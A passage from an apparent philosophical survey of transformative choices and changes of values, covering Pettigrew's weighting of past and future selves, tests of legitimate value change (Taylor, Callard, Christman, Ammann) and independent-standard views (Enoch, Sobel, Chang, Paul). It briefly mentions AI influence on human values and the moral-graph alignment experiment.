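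Even with a common scale, the formula's result can depend on how finely outcomes are described. In Pettigrew's example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcome as becoming Sophie's parent, all his selves rate it 2 and not adopting 1, so he should adopt. If he distinguishes between Sophie being an introvert and being an extrovert, his later selves will have strong and changing preferences between the two. With the numbers he chooses and equal weights, adopting then scores 0, so he should not adopt. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves would ever care about. That seems the right level of detail in principle, but someone facing a transformative experience may have no idea what those things will be.

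### How much weight each self should have

Pettigrew thinks rationality places very few constraints on the weights, but that there are moral reasons for giving weight to some selves. He argues that because a person chooses for all their selves, they normally owe each one at least some weight, and may owe more to a future self whom the decision will affect disproportionately. They owe no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. For instance, someone who now thinks eating meat is seriously wrong can ignore the wishes of their earlier self who enjoyed it.

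Past selves are the most disputed members of the group. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base decisions about their own lives partly on what they wanted ten years ago. A possible counterexample is Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without religious comfort but who, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. Pettigrew doesn't think this refutes Brandt, because he suspects that Bill still holds his old values and is only tempted to act against them. By contrast, if a woman had sincerely converted in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* shortly before a fatal accident, few people would object to her calling a priest.

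Pettigrew appeals instead to the sacrifices past selves have made. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, studying hard at school so that she could support herself, and seeing less of her friends. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Her earlier self did the work that earned her university place, and Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give that self's wishes some weight. He compares her to a young woman deciding whether to go to university, who considers the wishes of a dead grandmother who made sacrifices for her education.

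This is a good reason for gratitude, which resembles the loyalty the young Russian's wife feels towards him. But the reason doesn't show that Blandine's old values were better than her new ones. It also applies only when a past self has made sacrifices, so it isn't a defence of old values in general.

Pettigrew draws on Parfit's idea of psychological connection to weigh future selves. People may give more weight to selves who share their memories, beliefs and values, and less to those who seem alien. This is awkward for anyone considering long reflection, because it allows someone like Ana to discount her later self most heavily when reflection would transform her.

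Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests the idea on two people with pension plans. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money, since he is more closely connected to his present self. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later, so the same argument favours the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for her to give more weight to her later self, because its values are morally better.

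Pettigrew's formula can accommodate that judgement, and Burri sees this flexibility as its main limitation. Since the only rational constraint on the weights is that they add up to 1, almost any decision maximizes the weighted average for some choice of weights. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better as a practical guide. To use the formula, people have to say how much they are discounting a self they would rather not think about, but most of the justification for a choice has to come from the reasons they give for the weights.

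### Future selves as other people

Paul's account of first-person choice suggests a different objection to Pettigrew's method, which is that it treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Paul thinks Sally would be inauthentic if she chose whether to have a child by following surveys of parents. Ana might feel similarly alienated by a calculation that gave her later self's wishes a fixed weight, because she would be acting on behalf of several selves when she wanted to decide how to live.

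Parts of Pettigrew's theory answer this worry. He denies that people must give all their selves equal weight, because doing so could alienate them from their own decisions. He also thinks that selves have a claim on one another that strangers lack, because they belong to the same person. Pettigrew notes that people who fail to save for old age attract criticism that sounds moral, as if they were being selfish towards someone else, so people ordinarily already treat future selves a little like other people.

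These replies address the feeling of alienation better than they address a difference between selves and citizens. An official who divides a budget between libraries and parks is usually choosing for people who will exist either way, whereas Ana is choosing whether her later self will exist at all. If she stays as she is, there will be no later self to complain of being outvoted, and if she changes, the self who objected will be gone. Averaging is a fair way to divide something between two claimants, but it is less clear why we should use it to decide which of them will exist.

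### Nudges and happy parents

Pettigrew has applied his method to Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test for nudges. The obvious way to stop a nudge from passing merely because it has changed people's values is to ask for their approval both before and after it. Pettigrew argues that this is not enough and gives two examples, in which a childless person could adopt and has the following ratings:

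| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If these people don't adopt, their ratings don't change. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adoption would pass the double test. Yet it would move them from a life they rate 120 to one they come to rate only 12. If the present self has a weight of 3/4 and the later self 1/4, parenthood scores 96 + 3 = 99 and remaining child-free scores 120. Pettigrew therefore replaces the double test with one that uses weighted scores. On this test, a nudge is legitimate only if it leads to the option that scores higher both by the weights the person uses beforehand and by those they use afterwards.

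This verdict, which goes against both selves' preferences, depends on leaving out a merely possible self. If the disappointed parent's rating of 8 for a child-free life also counted, that life would score 90 + 2 = 92 and parenthood would score higher. The verdict also assumes that the selves rate lives on a common scale. If parenthood has made the person less ready to give high ratings, without making their life worse in their own eyes, the fall from 128 to 12 is no reason against adopting.

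The happy parent illustrates the opposite risk. With the same weights, parenthood scores 6 + 32 = 38 against 12, so Pettigrew would allow a government to nudge this person into adopting, although they currently prefer not to. An experience that installed an intense love of closets could produce the same numbers. If the present self doesn't find such a love abhorrent, it still owes the later self some weight, and with ratings this far apart, any weight above 1/30 would favor the closet. Someone who objects because of how the love of closets came about is relying on something the weighted average leaves out.

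Pettigrew places strict limits on governments. Before nudging people towards a transformative choice, officials would have to find out what weights those people give their different selves. Many people have never thought about it, and for them he requires strong evidence of how they would set the weights if they did. He doesn't let officials choose the weights for them, because a government that shaped its citizens' ends this way would be abusing its power, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools.

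### Who sets the weights

The same question arises within one person, because Ana's two selves may disagree about how much weight each should get, as well as about how good the two lives are. Suppose her earlier self gives her later self a weight of 1/4. Change then scores 3.75, so she should stay. If she changed anyway, her later self might give herself a weight of 3/4, which would raise the score to 7.25 and justify her choice.

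Pettigrew answers that the self who is choosing sets the weights. When people choose on behalf of others, they must give those others some weight, but he thinks they need not ask what weights the others would have used. This avoids a regress by letting the earlier self decide. She must still give her later self some weight, but she also decides which values are too abhorrent to count, and the young Russian would surely have put his middle-aged self's values in that category. The later self's values are therefore most likely to be excluded when the two selves disagree most deeply.

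Ana's two selves could propose different weights and still accept the same choice, as long as both weights fell on the same side of 4/7. For the happy parent, a disagreement about weights would affect the result only if the two selves disagreed about whether the later one deserved even a thirtieth of the weight.

Where the weights do matter, the selves might try to compromise on them too. If each of Ana's selves gave the other's view of the weights a quarter of the say, and kept revising their views this way, they would converge on equal weights, and Ana would stay by 6 to 5.5. But suppose she had spent the year with the cult leader, and her later self gave her earlier self no weight at all. The earlier self would begin by giving the later one a weight of 0.25, then about 0.44, then about 0.58, which is enough for Change to win, and would eventually approach 1, while the later self's view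 stayed the same. Because a self who concedes nothing ends up with all the weight, a compromise on the weights favours whichever change leaves Ana least willing to listen to her earlier self.

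## Judging how the values changed

People who object to the values Ana brings home from a year with the cult leader will probably start with what the leader did to her, not how strongly she holds them. On this view, a change of values is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way rather than through manipulation or damage.

An earlier self who judges procedures also considers how its values would change, but it does so by its own standards, so it might approve a bad procedure or reject a good one. Several philosophers have tried to say what makes a procedure for changing values good.

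### Taylor on reasoning in transitions

The philosopher Charles Taylor doubts that anyone can prove a moral outlook correct from a neutral starting point. In *Sources of the Self* (1989) and the essay *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993), he argues that people can still show that one outlook is better than another by examining the move between them. He calls this reasoning in transitions. A move from outlook A to B is a gain if it resolves a contradiction in A, clears up a confusion that A depended on, or recognizes something important that A left out.

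Taylor's example is Joe, who isn't sure that he loves Anne because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that the two feelings exclude each other. His doubt goes away when he realizes that people often resent those they love. The earlier Joe could have accepted this correction if someone had pointed out his assumption, but the later Joe could return to his doubt only by becoming confused again.

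Later approval doesn't establish this asymmetry. Someone who has taken the murder pill approves of the change, but can't name a mistake that they would have recognized before taking it. A man who has lost a racial prejudice can name one, because even while prejudiced he thought it unfair to blame people for faults they don't have.

Some changes of values look like gains in both directions. Suppose Ana leaves politics for a monastery and says that ambition had kept her from noticing anything quiet. A monk who leaves the same monastery for politics says that contemplation had let him ignore people who needed help. Both have noticed something real that their former outlook left out. A third outlook may include both insights, and adopting it would be a gain for either of them. If no single life can combine the two, Taylor's method gives Ana no reason to prefer one life to the other.

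The method also needs someone who understands both outlooks. In *What must be lost*, Bailey (2023) argues that a change in sensibility, a person's emotional orientation to the world, can destroy that understanding. As a child she adored ornate Rococo art, and now she loves only symmetry and stark forms. She may still remember how intensely she admired a painting like Fragonard's *The Swing*. But its frills now put her off at once, so she can't see it as beautiful, and her old admiration no longer makes sense to her from the inside. Bailey also cites studies by Levine and colleagues, who found that the more people's opinion of an event had changed, the less accurately they remembered how they had felt about it.

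This makes it easy to mistake a change of taste for the correction of an error. If the old outlook has become unintelligible, going back to it will always look like becoming confused. Bailey doesn't think the loss is inevitable. Some people move between very different social worlds and keep a sensibility for each, and nostalgia suggests that part of the old feeling often survives. Ana could also tell her story to someone who still holds her former values and ask whether they recognize the mistake she says she made.

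### Callard on aspiration

Taylor's account suits someone who can already describe both outlooks. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people can rationally work towards a value they don't yet have. They act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons aimed at a good of which they have only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In one of her examples, a student in a music appreciation class suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. She may need other motives to keep going, such as a good grade or some chocolate. But if she got the grade and still heard nothing more in the music, she would think she had failed.

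The student regards her present taste as defective and measures it against that of the person she hopes to become. So on Callard's account, the earlier self works to change her taste by the later self's standard. The later self's approval counts for more here than it does for Paul's vampire neighbour, because the student was already trying to acquire the taste she now has, while the neighbour had not been trying to acquire a vampire's values.

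Callard thinks many apparent leaps have this structure. People often spend years thinking and learning about parenthood before they have a child, so the decision is one moment in a longer change. That seems true of many parents, but other people change for the better without aiming to. A man might take in his orphaned nephew purely out of duty and come to love him. Nobody would think less of that love because he hadn't foreseen it.

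An inkling is not enough either, because a recruit to a cult may also sense that its leader understands something precious, and may work as hard as the music student does. Both have to trust a teacher because they can't yet judge for themselves, and a manipulator can exploit that trust. The difference tends to show later, as the student gradually learns to hear things on her own and may decide that her teacher overrates Brahms. A recruit who can only ever repeat the leader's verdicts has learned only to obey.

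### Christman on alienation

John Christman's test applies whether or not anyone intended the change. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asked whether a person would have resisted a desire's development if they had attended to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether a person would be alienated from a value if they reflected on it in light of how they came to have it. Being alienated means experiencing the value as foreign and wanting to disown it, which is stronger than lacking enthusiasm for it.

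A case in Carlsmith's essay on idealized values fits this test well. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. She would reject the feeling if she knew this. By contrast, a woman who learns that she loves the sea because her grandfather took her sailing will probably love it no less, even though she didn't choose how her feeling arose any more than Betty did.

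Christman's approach respects the person's own verdict but requires it to take account of how the values changed. However, that verdict comes from the later self. If the cult has changed Ana thoroughly enough, she could learn exactly how the leader wore her down with hunger and sleepless nights, and be grateful to him for it. Christman therefore requires that the reflection itself be free of distorting influences. That excludes Ana's gratitude if the cult has distorted her thinking, but someone still has to say which influences distort thinking and which improve it.

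The test can also wrongly reject a value. Suppose a man learns that his generosity began in childhood as a fear of hell. He may feel that it was never really his and want to give it up, even though it stopped depending on that fear long ago. Learning where a value came from can be a good reason to re-examine it, but he may find that it is still worth keeping.

### Brainwashing and insight

Carlsmith gives two cases in which insight is hard to distinguish from brainwashing. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He may consider the novel brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would think it had shown him a more compelling way to live.

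The other case involves machines that produce bliss. People who regularly spend time in them come to regard that time as the highest good, because it produces such strong reward signals in their brains. These signals are the same kind that travel, good food or romantic love produce. Someone who now cares about many things besides pleasure knows that the machine would change his mind. He can't tell whether it would give him an addiction that he would endorse or show him how good such experiences are.

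One proposed criterion is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince a crowd of anything, the crowd's agreement is no sign that he is right. The same goes for a flashing pattern of pixels that could implant any belief. But an argument for vegetarianism should stop working if its facts about farms are replaced with irrelevant ones.

The novel is acceptable by this criterion because it converts people through its content, and a cookery book would not have the same effect. The machine looks worse, since it could presumably make people devoted to counting sand by giving them the same bliss whenever they counted.

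Carlsmith thinks the criterion rules out some acceptable changes and allows some bad ones. Much ordinary attachment is indifferent to content. People who love their home town would mostly have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and the same is true of families, but few of them regard that love as the result of manipulation. Some messages, meanwhile, might take over a mind because of their content, by exploiting a particular fear or weakness, and the criterion would allow them. People who think that idealized attitudes create value also can't distrust the orator for the usual reason, that his success has no connection with the truth, because they recognize no independent truth about value.

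Taylor's method does better with the novel, because it directs attention to what the book does to its readers. If the novel makes an altruist realize that he helps people mainly to feel superior to them, it has exposed something he would already have called a fault. He might then drop the pose and still help people. If the novel works by making every generous character ridiculous and every selfish one witty, it has corrected no error, and an equally clever novel could change his values back. The machine is a harder case. Its visitors may really have underrated pleasure, as people who have never been in love underrate love. That would explain why they now value pleasure more, but not why they have stopped caring about their friends.

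### Ammann on legitimate value change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann judges changes of values by how much control people have over the process. Her main example compares Daniel and Elsa, who both come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that his friend hears something valuable that he is missing, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members appreciate it. Since both end up with the same harmless taste, the objection to Elsa's change must be to how she acquired it.

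Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it can describe how a government came to power rather than how good its policies are. She proposes that a change of values is more legitimate the more the person determined the process and the better able they were to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to decide.

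The account allows for intermediate cases. Finley had no interest in jazz, and no inkling of its value, until a recommendation system began showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they were obsessed. The company had designed the system largely to make money, and the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced Finley, and Ammann concludes that the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She offers the account as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education, where adults deliberately shape the values of people who have little say.

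Requiring that people have control over changes to their values explains some cases better than requiring that values change only through reasons. An antidepressant can chemically alter what a patient cares about, but few people object if the patient chose the drug, knew what it might do and can stop taking it.

However, being able to stop does little to protect someone who no longer wants to. Suppose Elsa had always been free to leave her cult, but each week there left her a little less able to see why anyone would, and so she stayed. Her freedom to leave would protect her only if she could still feel the force of the reasons she once had for leaving. Franklin-Hall requires something similar when he says that people have revised a value only if they can still appreciate its appeal.

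Some worthwhile changes also leave no way to turn back. One reader of Ammann's work compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The reader argued that crossing should be acceptable if both the present person and their idealized self would approve. Ammann sees the attraction of this but is wary of appealing to the idealized self, because there may be several such selves and nobody knows what they would accept. She admits that her own standard is so cautious that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless each person had some way to back out. But she thinks that abandoning the standard would risk much worse.

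Her main concern is AI systems, which she expects to become increasingly able to influence what people value. She argues that they should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Her argument assumes that human values are malleable, as does *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Some critics reply that only instrumental preferences change, while people's ultimate values stay fixed and include values about how the rest should develop. This describes Fred and his diamond well enough, but it is less convincing for Daniel, unless his love of jazz was already present in some form when he fell asleep at the concert.

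### Small steps that approve one another

A comment on Carlsmith's essay suggests a different way to control a long change of values. Many idealizations are self-ratifying, so the later self's approval of the whole process is a weak test. People could instead take small steps, approving each step before they take it. They might first remove the threats and destructive conflicts that keep them from thinking clearly, and then let the people they have become choose the next improvement. The commenter was almost certainly the AI researcher Paul Christiano, because the comment refers to its writer's earlier sketch of a similar process, which Carlsmith dates to 2012, the year Christiano published *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

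The advice resembles what Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended for big decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought people could act reasonably by making such a change less abrupt and easier to undo, for instance by living together before they marry. The entry also raises the question of whether each small step could be rational even if making the whole change at once is not.

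A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how impartial Ana is. At 0 she always puts her brother first, and at 10 he matters no more to her than a stranger does. Each self accepts a successor whose values are at most 2 points from its own.

| Step | Change | Accepted by the self taking it? | Accepted by the first self? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | Yes | Yes |
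| 2 | 2 to 4 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 6 to 8 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 8 to 10 | Yes | No |

Five approved steps take Ana to 10, which her first self rejects. With smaller steps, she would just need more of them to get there. Requiring approval from the last two selves instead of one wouldn't help much either, since Ana could still reach 10 in nine steps. If every earlier self had to approve, she could never get beyond 2, but then the first self would have a permanent veto and the chain of approvals would add nothing. She could also halve the permitted distance each time. The total would then never reach 4, because the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... always stays below it. That limits the drift, but only because the first self has decided how far its successors may go.

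In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar chain that ends worse. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% more willing to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, and he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. But the pill would make the next one slightly easier to accept. Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it, for example by arranging to lose something precious if he goes further. Like Parfit's Russian, he would then have a later self who might want the arrangement undone.

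Gandhi can see where the pills lead, and foresight alone may be enough to stop the chain. Suppose Ana's selves can all predict what their successors will do, and each takes the next two-point step only if the chain will end within 2 points of its own values. The self at 8 would move to 10. The self at 6 would stay put, because moving to 8 would lead to 10, which is too far. The self at 4 can therefore move safely to 6. The self at 2 would stay put, because moving to 4 would lead to 6. So Ana's first self can move to 2, knowing that the chain will end there.

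Foresight does block the chain in this case. But whether Ana should take a first step that she finds acceptable in itself would then depend, oddly, on where the scale ends, even though she will never get that far. If the scale ended at 8 instead of 10, the self at 6 would move, the self at 4 would stay, and the self at 2 would move to 4, so the first self would refuse to move at all.

More importantly, foresight works here only because the selves judge the values Ana would end up with. If her first self cared only that each step came about in a good way, it could foresee ending at 10 and still go ahead. Carlsmith makes the related point that someone can predict accurately how the egoist novel would change him and still wonder whether the change would be an improvement. In practice Ana's foresight would also be poor, because a self at 0 may not understand why a self at 8 values impartiality.

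The weakness of the model is that the selves approve of one another merely for being similar, and small differences add up no matter how many approvals there are. A chain of reasons can avoid this problem. In a long proof, each line follows from the ones before, so the conclusion can be sound even if it astonishes the person who wrote the first line. If each of Ana's steps corrected a mistake that the self taking it could recognize, her first self's horror at the 10 would count for less, and she could try to lead that self through the corrections one at a time. But a change of values is rarely as orderly as a proof, and people can no longer check a step once they have forgotten why they took it. Christiano acknowledges in his comment that the method has limits, because people who have repaired what is most obviously wrong with their situation still face hard questions about which further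 idealizations are best.

### The moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman turned an idea like Taylor's into an experiment. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), they recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans to help decide which values a chatbot should follow when giving advice. They chose three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

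A language model interviewed the participants about how the chatbot should respond. It tried to get past slogans and political positions to find out what a good adviser would pay attention to in that situation, and summarized the answer as a value. Participants then read short stories about people who had moved from acting on one value to acting on another in the same context, and judged whether those people had become wiser. When enough participants agreed that they had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network is the moral graph, and the values on which the arrows converge are the recommended ones.

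Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although the researchers had not told anyone whom to treat as an expert. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recognize good judges without naming them beforehand. It also suggests that people who disagree about abortion can sometimes agree about what makes advice on it better.

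The experiment is a less direct test of whether a change of values is a gain. Participants judged brief stories about other people, and most had not lived through the change themselves. A language model wrote the stories, and a fluent writer can make almost any conversion sound like growth. Taylor's method depends on the reverse change being less convincing, so the crucial comparison would give other participants an equally good story in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one. The high fairness ratings show that people liked the process, but they might also like a process that was persuasive in the wrong way. The experiment also asked only Americans about only three questions, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would judge the same values to be wiser.

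The paper dealt with collecting and combining values and left training a model on them for later. Edelman and colleagues have since widened the project in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which argues that institutions as well as AI systems need richer descriptions of what people value than lists of preferences. It sets out a research programme and does not test the graph again.

### Whether legitimacy is itself a value judgment

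One objection to all these tests is that they bring back the disagreement they were meant to avoid. Ana thinks that the cult's sleepless nights distorted her judgement and that a debate would have improved it. A mystic might say that exhaustion breaks down the vanity that debates encourage. If Ana replies that people judge better when they are calm and rested, she is relying on a view about what good judgement is. Carlsmith argues, against idealization in general, that if there is no independent truth about value, the facts alone won't establish why calm judgement is better than heated judgement, or what counts as a bias.

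One reply is that people often agree about methods even when they disagree about values. People who love jazz and people who hate it will both object to what happened to Elsa. This agreement is useful, but it is more limited than the example suggests. Religious parents and secular teachers may each call what they do to children education and what the other does indoctrination.

Another reply is that some rules about how values are changed are in almost everyone's interest. Whatever people value, false beliefs will usually make it harder to achieve, so they have a reason to avoid being deceived. Like the ancient Greeks, they also have a reason to make sure they can reverse the change in case they are wrong. These reasons count against the worst ways of changing values without assuming much about which values are best. But they don't rule out the egoist novel, which involves no deception, and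 they won't persuade someone who is certain of being right.

Taylor would accept that his method depends on values, since he never claimed to judge from a neutral standpoint. Ana has to begin with the standards she has, but she can revise any of them when she recognizes a mistake in it. The mystic can argue with her on the same terms by showing her some vanity in her debates that she herself would deplore. That would teach her something about her method. But she has no reason to go along with him if he can only tell her that she would agree after a week without sleep.

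Carlsmith goes further and suspects that the search for a procedure with built-in authority has no end. Any procedure he treated as final could itself rest on an error, so he feels the need for another check. If ten copies of him thought about each step for a thousand years, he would wonder why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. He suspects that at some point people have to choose which influences to trust. By choosing, they partly create the selves whose values they were trying to discover.

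This may be all Ana needs to turn down the cult, since she is entitled to decide whose influence she will accept. It gives her less to say to a woman who has come home from the cult happy. Ana can say that she would never have chosen that way of changing her values, but if choice is the only test, the woman can say the same about Ana's debates.

Even if people agreed on a test of legitimacy, they could not use it alone to judge the values someone ends up with. Ana could reach one set of values through her retreat and another through her debates, without being deceived and with all her options open. Both changes would be legitimate, yet they would lead to incompatible lives. Someone might also set out freely, with a clear head and a good teacher, to acquire a taste for bullfighting. Daniel acquired his taste for jazz in much the same way, so any difference between the two cases lies in what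 each person came to love.

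## Views on which neither self's endorsement decides

One explanation of the difference between bullfighting and jazz is that jazz is worth loving and the slow killing of a bull isn't. If so, a man who learns to enjoy bullfights has changed for the worse, even though he wanted the taste beforehand and is pleased with it now. On this view, a change of values is an improvement if it brings people closer to what is in fact valuable, or to what is good for them. Either self's approval is at most evidence of improvement.

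What is valuable can differ from what is good for a person. Bullfights might enrich the man's life and still be a bad thing to love because of what happens to the bull. Philosophers also disagree about what is good for people. Hedonists think that only pleasure is, while others add friendship, knowledge or achievement. But they can all agree that someone might be wrong about what is good for them both before and after a change of values.

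An independent standard also lets us judge the result of a change separately from how it came about. If a drug made a cruel man compassionate, his values would have improved even if someone had given it to him secretly. Even months of honest reflection could leave a kind man colder. Someone who accepts the standard can still object to the drug, because it may be wrong to improve people without their consent.

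### Enoch's watch

David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people who try to improve their judgement before relying on it already assume a standard of this kind. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares idealizing one's judgement to maintaining a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and a new battery would achieve nothing. Similarly, if Ana is trying to detect what is valuable, she has good reason to wait until she is rested and well informed. But if her attitudes create value, it is unclear why the attitudes she has when tired and ignorant shouldn't create it just as well.

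A defender of idealization could argue that idealized desires give more plausible results, since people's actual desires often lead them to things that do them no good. Enoch replies that many different theories could give plausible results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The fact that people ordinarily try to imagine their options vividly before deciding doesn't help, because in his view they do this because they think they are finding something out. He concedes that idealization is easier to justify for theorists who want to revise ordinary thinking about value instead of describing it. Sobel notes that several leading defenders, including Railton and Brandt, have presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

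Sobel's own reply is that idealizers are trying to find out what an option would be like, not to discover a fact about value. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are badly matched. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. If her desire survived an accurate picture of the marriage, it would be a desire for the marriage she would actually have. A subjectivist, who thinks that desires determine what is good for people, therefore has a reason to prefer informed desires without assuming that any desire is correct.

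Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because only these connect a person's good with the person as they are. Sobel finds this too strict: visitors ask locals where to eat, and it would be odd for them to reject the advice on the grounds that the resulting desire for a certain restaurant would feel alien.

This answers Enoch when a desire is faulty because of ignorance. It is less convincing for the other improvements that theories of idealization often include, such as greater calm or consistency. When Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, he might know exactly what the killing would be like. Removing his hatred does more than correct his expectations, so a subjectivist needs another reason to remove it, perhaps that Fred himself wishes he didn't hate. Sobel also accepts that his reason for idealizing weakens if nobody could have an accurate picture of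 all the options, as he had argued in 1994.

### Two watches that disagree

If there is an independent standard, at least one of Ana's two selves must be wrong, unless neither life is better. On Sobel's position, by contrast, both selves might picture both lives accurately, want different ones and make no mistake. If the earlier self's picture is inaccurate, that is a reason to inform her, but not yet a reason to replace her. Informing her, however, might require the experience that would change her values.

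Ana has no independent standard against which to check her old and new values. She can look for known faults in her judgment, such as exhaustion, fear or a strong motive for believing one answer. She can also ask whether people from very different backgrounds have come to the same view by different routes. Such agreement is some evidence that they have noticed something real, though a shared human nature might explain it equally well.

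She can also list what each life would contain. In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2015) discusses Mike May, who had an operation in 1999 that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. Chang argues that even if May couldn't know what seeing would be like, he could know that it might bring him closer to his family and make him less dependent on others for everyday tasks. Chang thinks that choices like his are mainly about how a life will go, and only partly about how it will feel. In her view, treating parenthood as a search for the best available experience would misunderstand the choice.

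A list like this gives May something to reason about, but he still has to weigh its items. Before the operation, he was an extremely capable blind man who had set downhill skiing records. Afterward, he struggled to recognize cans in a shop and to look at people while talking to them.

For Ana, the list is most useful for ruling out the cult, which would deprive her of sleep, friends and the freedom to leave. It is less useful for choosing between politics and a monastery, because each offers things most people would call good, and her selves will disagree about which matter more. She can't settle the disagreement by trusting whichever self is closer to the standard, because the selves disagree about what the standard requires.

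### Opting

Ana still has to do something, whether no standard ranks the two lives or one does and she can't discover the ranking. Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought the usual theory of decisions fails here. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones.

Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021), a blog post about Ullmann-Margalit's work, uses food shopping to illustrate how big decisions differ from smaller ones. Planning the week's groceries is a medium-sized decision, and people can sensibly weigh price against taste. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision. Deliberation would be pointless, so shoppers just pick. A big decision would be whether to take on the tastes, beliefs and habits of a friend from another culture.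 This would replace what Ullmann-Margalit calls a person's rationality base, the beliefs and desires they have to use to weigh their options. She says that in such cases people opt, rather than pick or choose.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, had already contrasted opting with converting and drifting. Converts often feel that something has overtaken them, while people who drift make one ordinary decision after another and later find themselves living a different life. People who opt know that they are making a momentous choice they can't undo, and they remain aware of the life they didn't choose.

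In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents. He eventually had a child and became boring in the way he had feared, but he was happy and seems to have approved of his new preferences. To the question of whether he opted rightly, she replies, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" She thinks he could not have chosen rationally, since neither set of preferences had a claim to settle the choice, but she hopes that people in his position can still opt reasonably.

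One reasonable approach is to take the small, reversible steps that she recommended. Neuroscience News describes similar strategies for life-changing decisions. People can try out a change before they commit to it, or limit the possible harm, for instance by finding somewhere to live before they emigrate. This advice is attractive because people can follow it without knowing which self is right. If Ana spends a month in the monastery and hates it, she will have lost only a month.

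Some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried in small steps. Even when small steps are possible, a person may drift into a major change instead of opting for it. An emigrant who goes abroad for a year and keeps extending the stay may realize after ten years that they never decided to leave home. They could set a date in advance for deciding whether to stay, but by then they would be judging with some of the tastes they had acquired abroad. Small steps therefore limit the damage from a mistake without showing whether there has been one.

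### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that people should make transformative choices for the sake of discovery. Philosophy Break quotes her as saying that "you decide whether you want to discover how your life will unfold". A woman who has no children can't put a value on what being a parent would be like for her, but she can put a value on finding out, because she already knows what it is to want to learn something. She can then use that value in the expected-value formula.

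Paul's proposal also avoids choosing between the two sets of preferences. Ana can set aside her selves' ratings of 2 and 9 and ask whether she would rather find out who reflection would make her or remain as she is. She can rationally go ahead if she is curious, without first approving of the values she will end up with, and it is just as rational to remain as she is if she isn't.

Chang thinks this misdescribes the choice. People considering having a child are deciding whether to bring someone into their lives and into the world, and it would be strange to have a child mainly to learn what it is like. That criticism seems fair for parenthood but weaker for Ana, since people often reflect to find out what they will come to think.

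Agnes Callard's objection that a wish for discovery gives no way to rank different discoveries is harder to answer. Suppose a woman could have a child, enter a convent or join the navy, but has time for only one. Each would teach her something she couldn't learn otherwise and change what she cares about, so a wish to discover who she would become is a reason for all three. If she says she is more curious about motherhood, something about it must already appeal to her. That appeal explains her choice better than the wish for discovery does, and Callard would treat it as the kind of inkling from which aspiration begins.

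The cult would also show Ana who she could become. Paul can exclude some terrible discoveries, because she sets aside experiences that people know are bad without having to imagine them, such as being eaten by a shark. But people who have been through the cult say it was wonderful, and Ana can contradict them only by appealing to her present values. Her curiosity is also one of her present values. Although Paul's proposal doesn't require the earlier self to endorse the new values, it lets the earlier self decide whether a later self will ever hold them.

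### Chang on commitment

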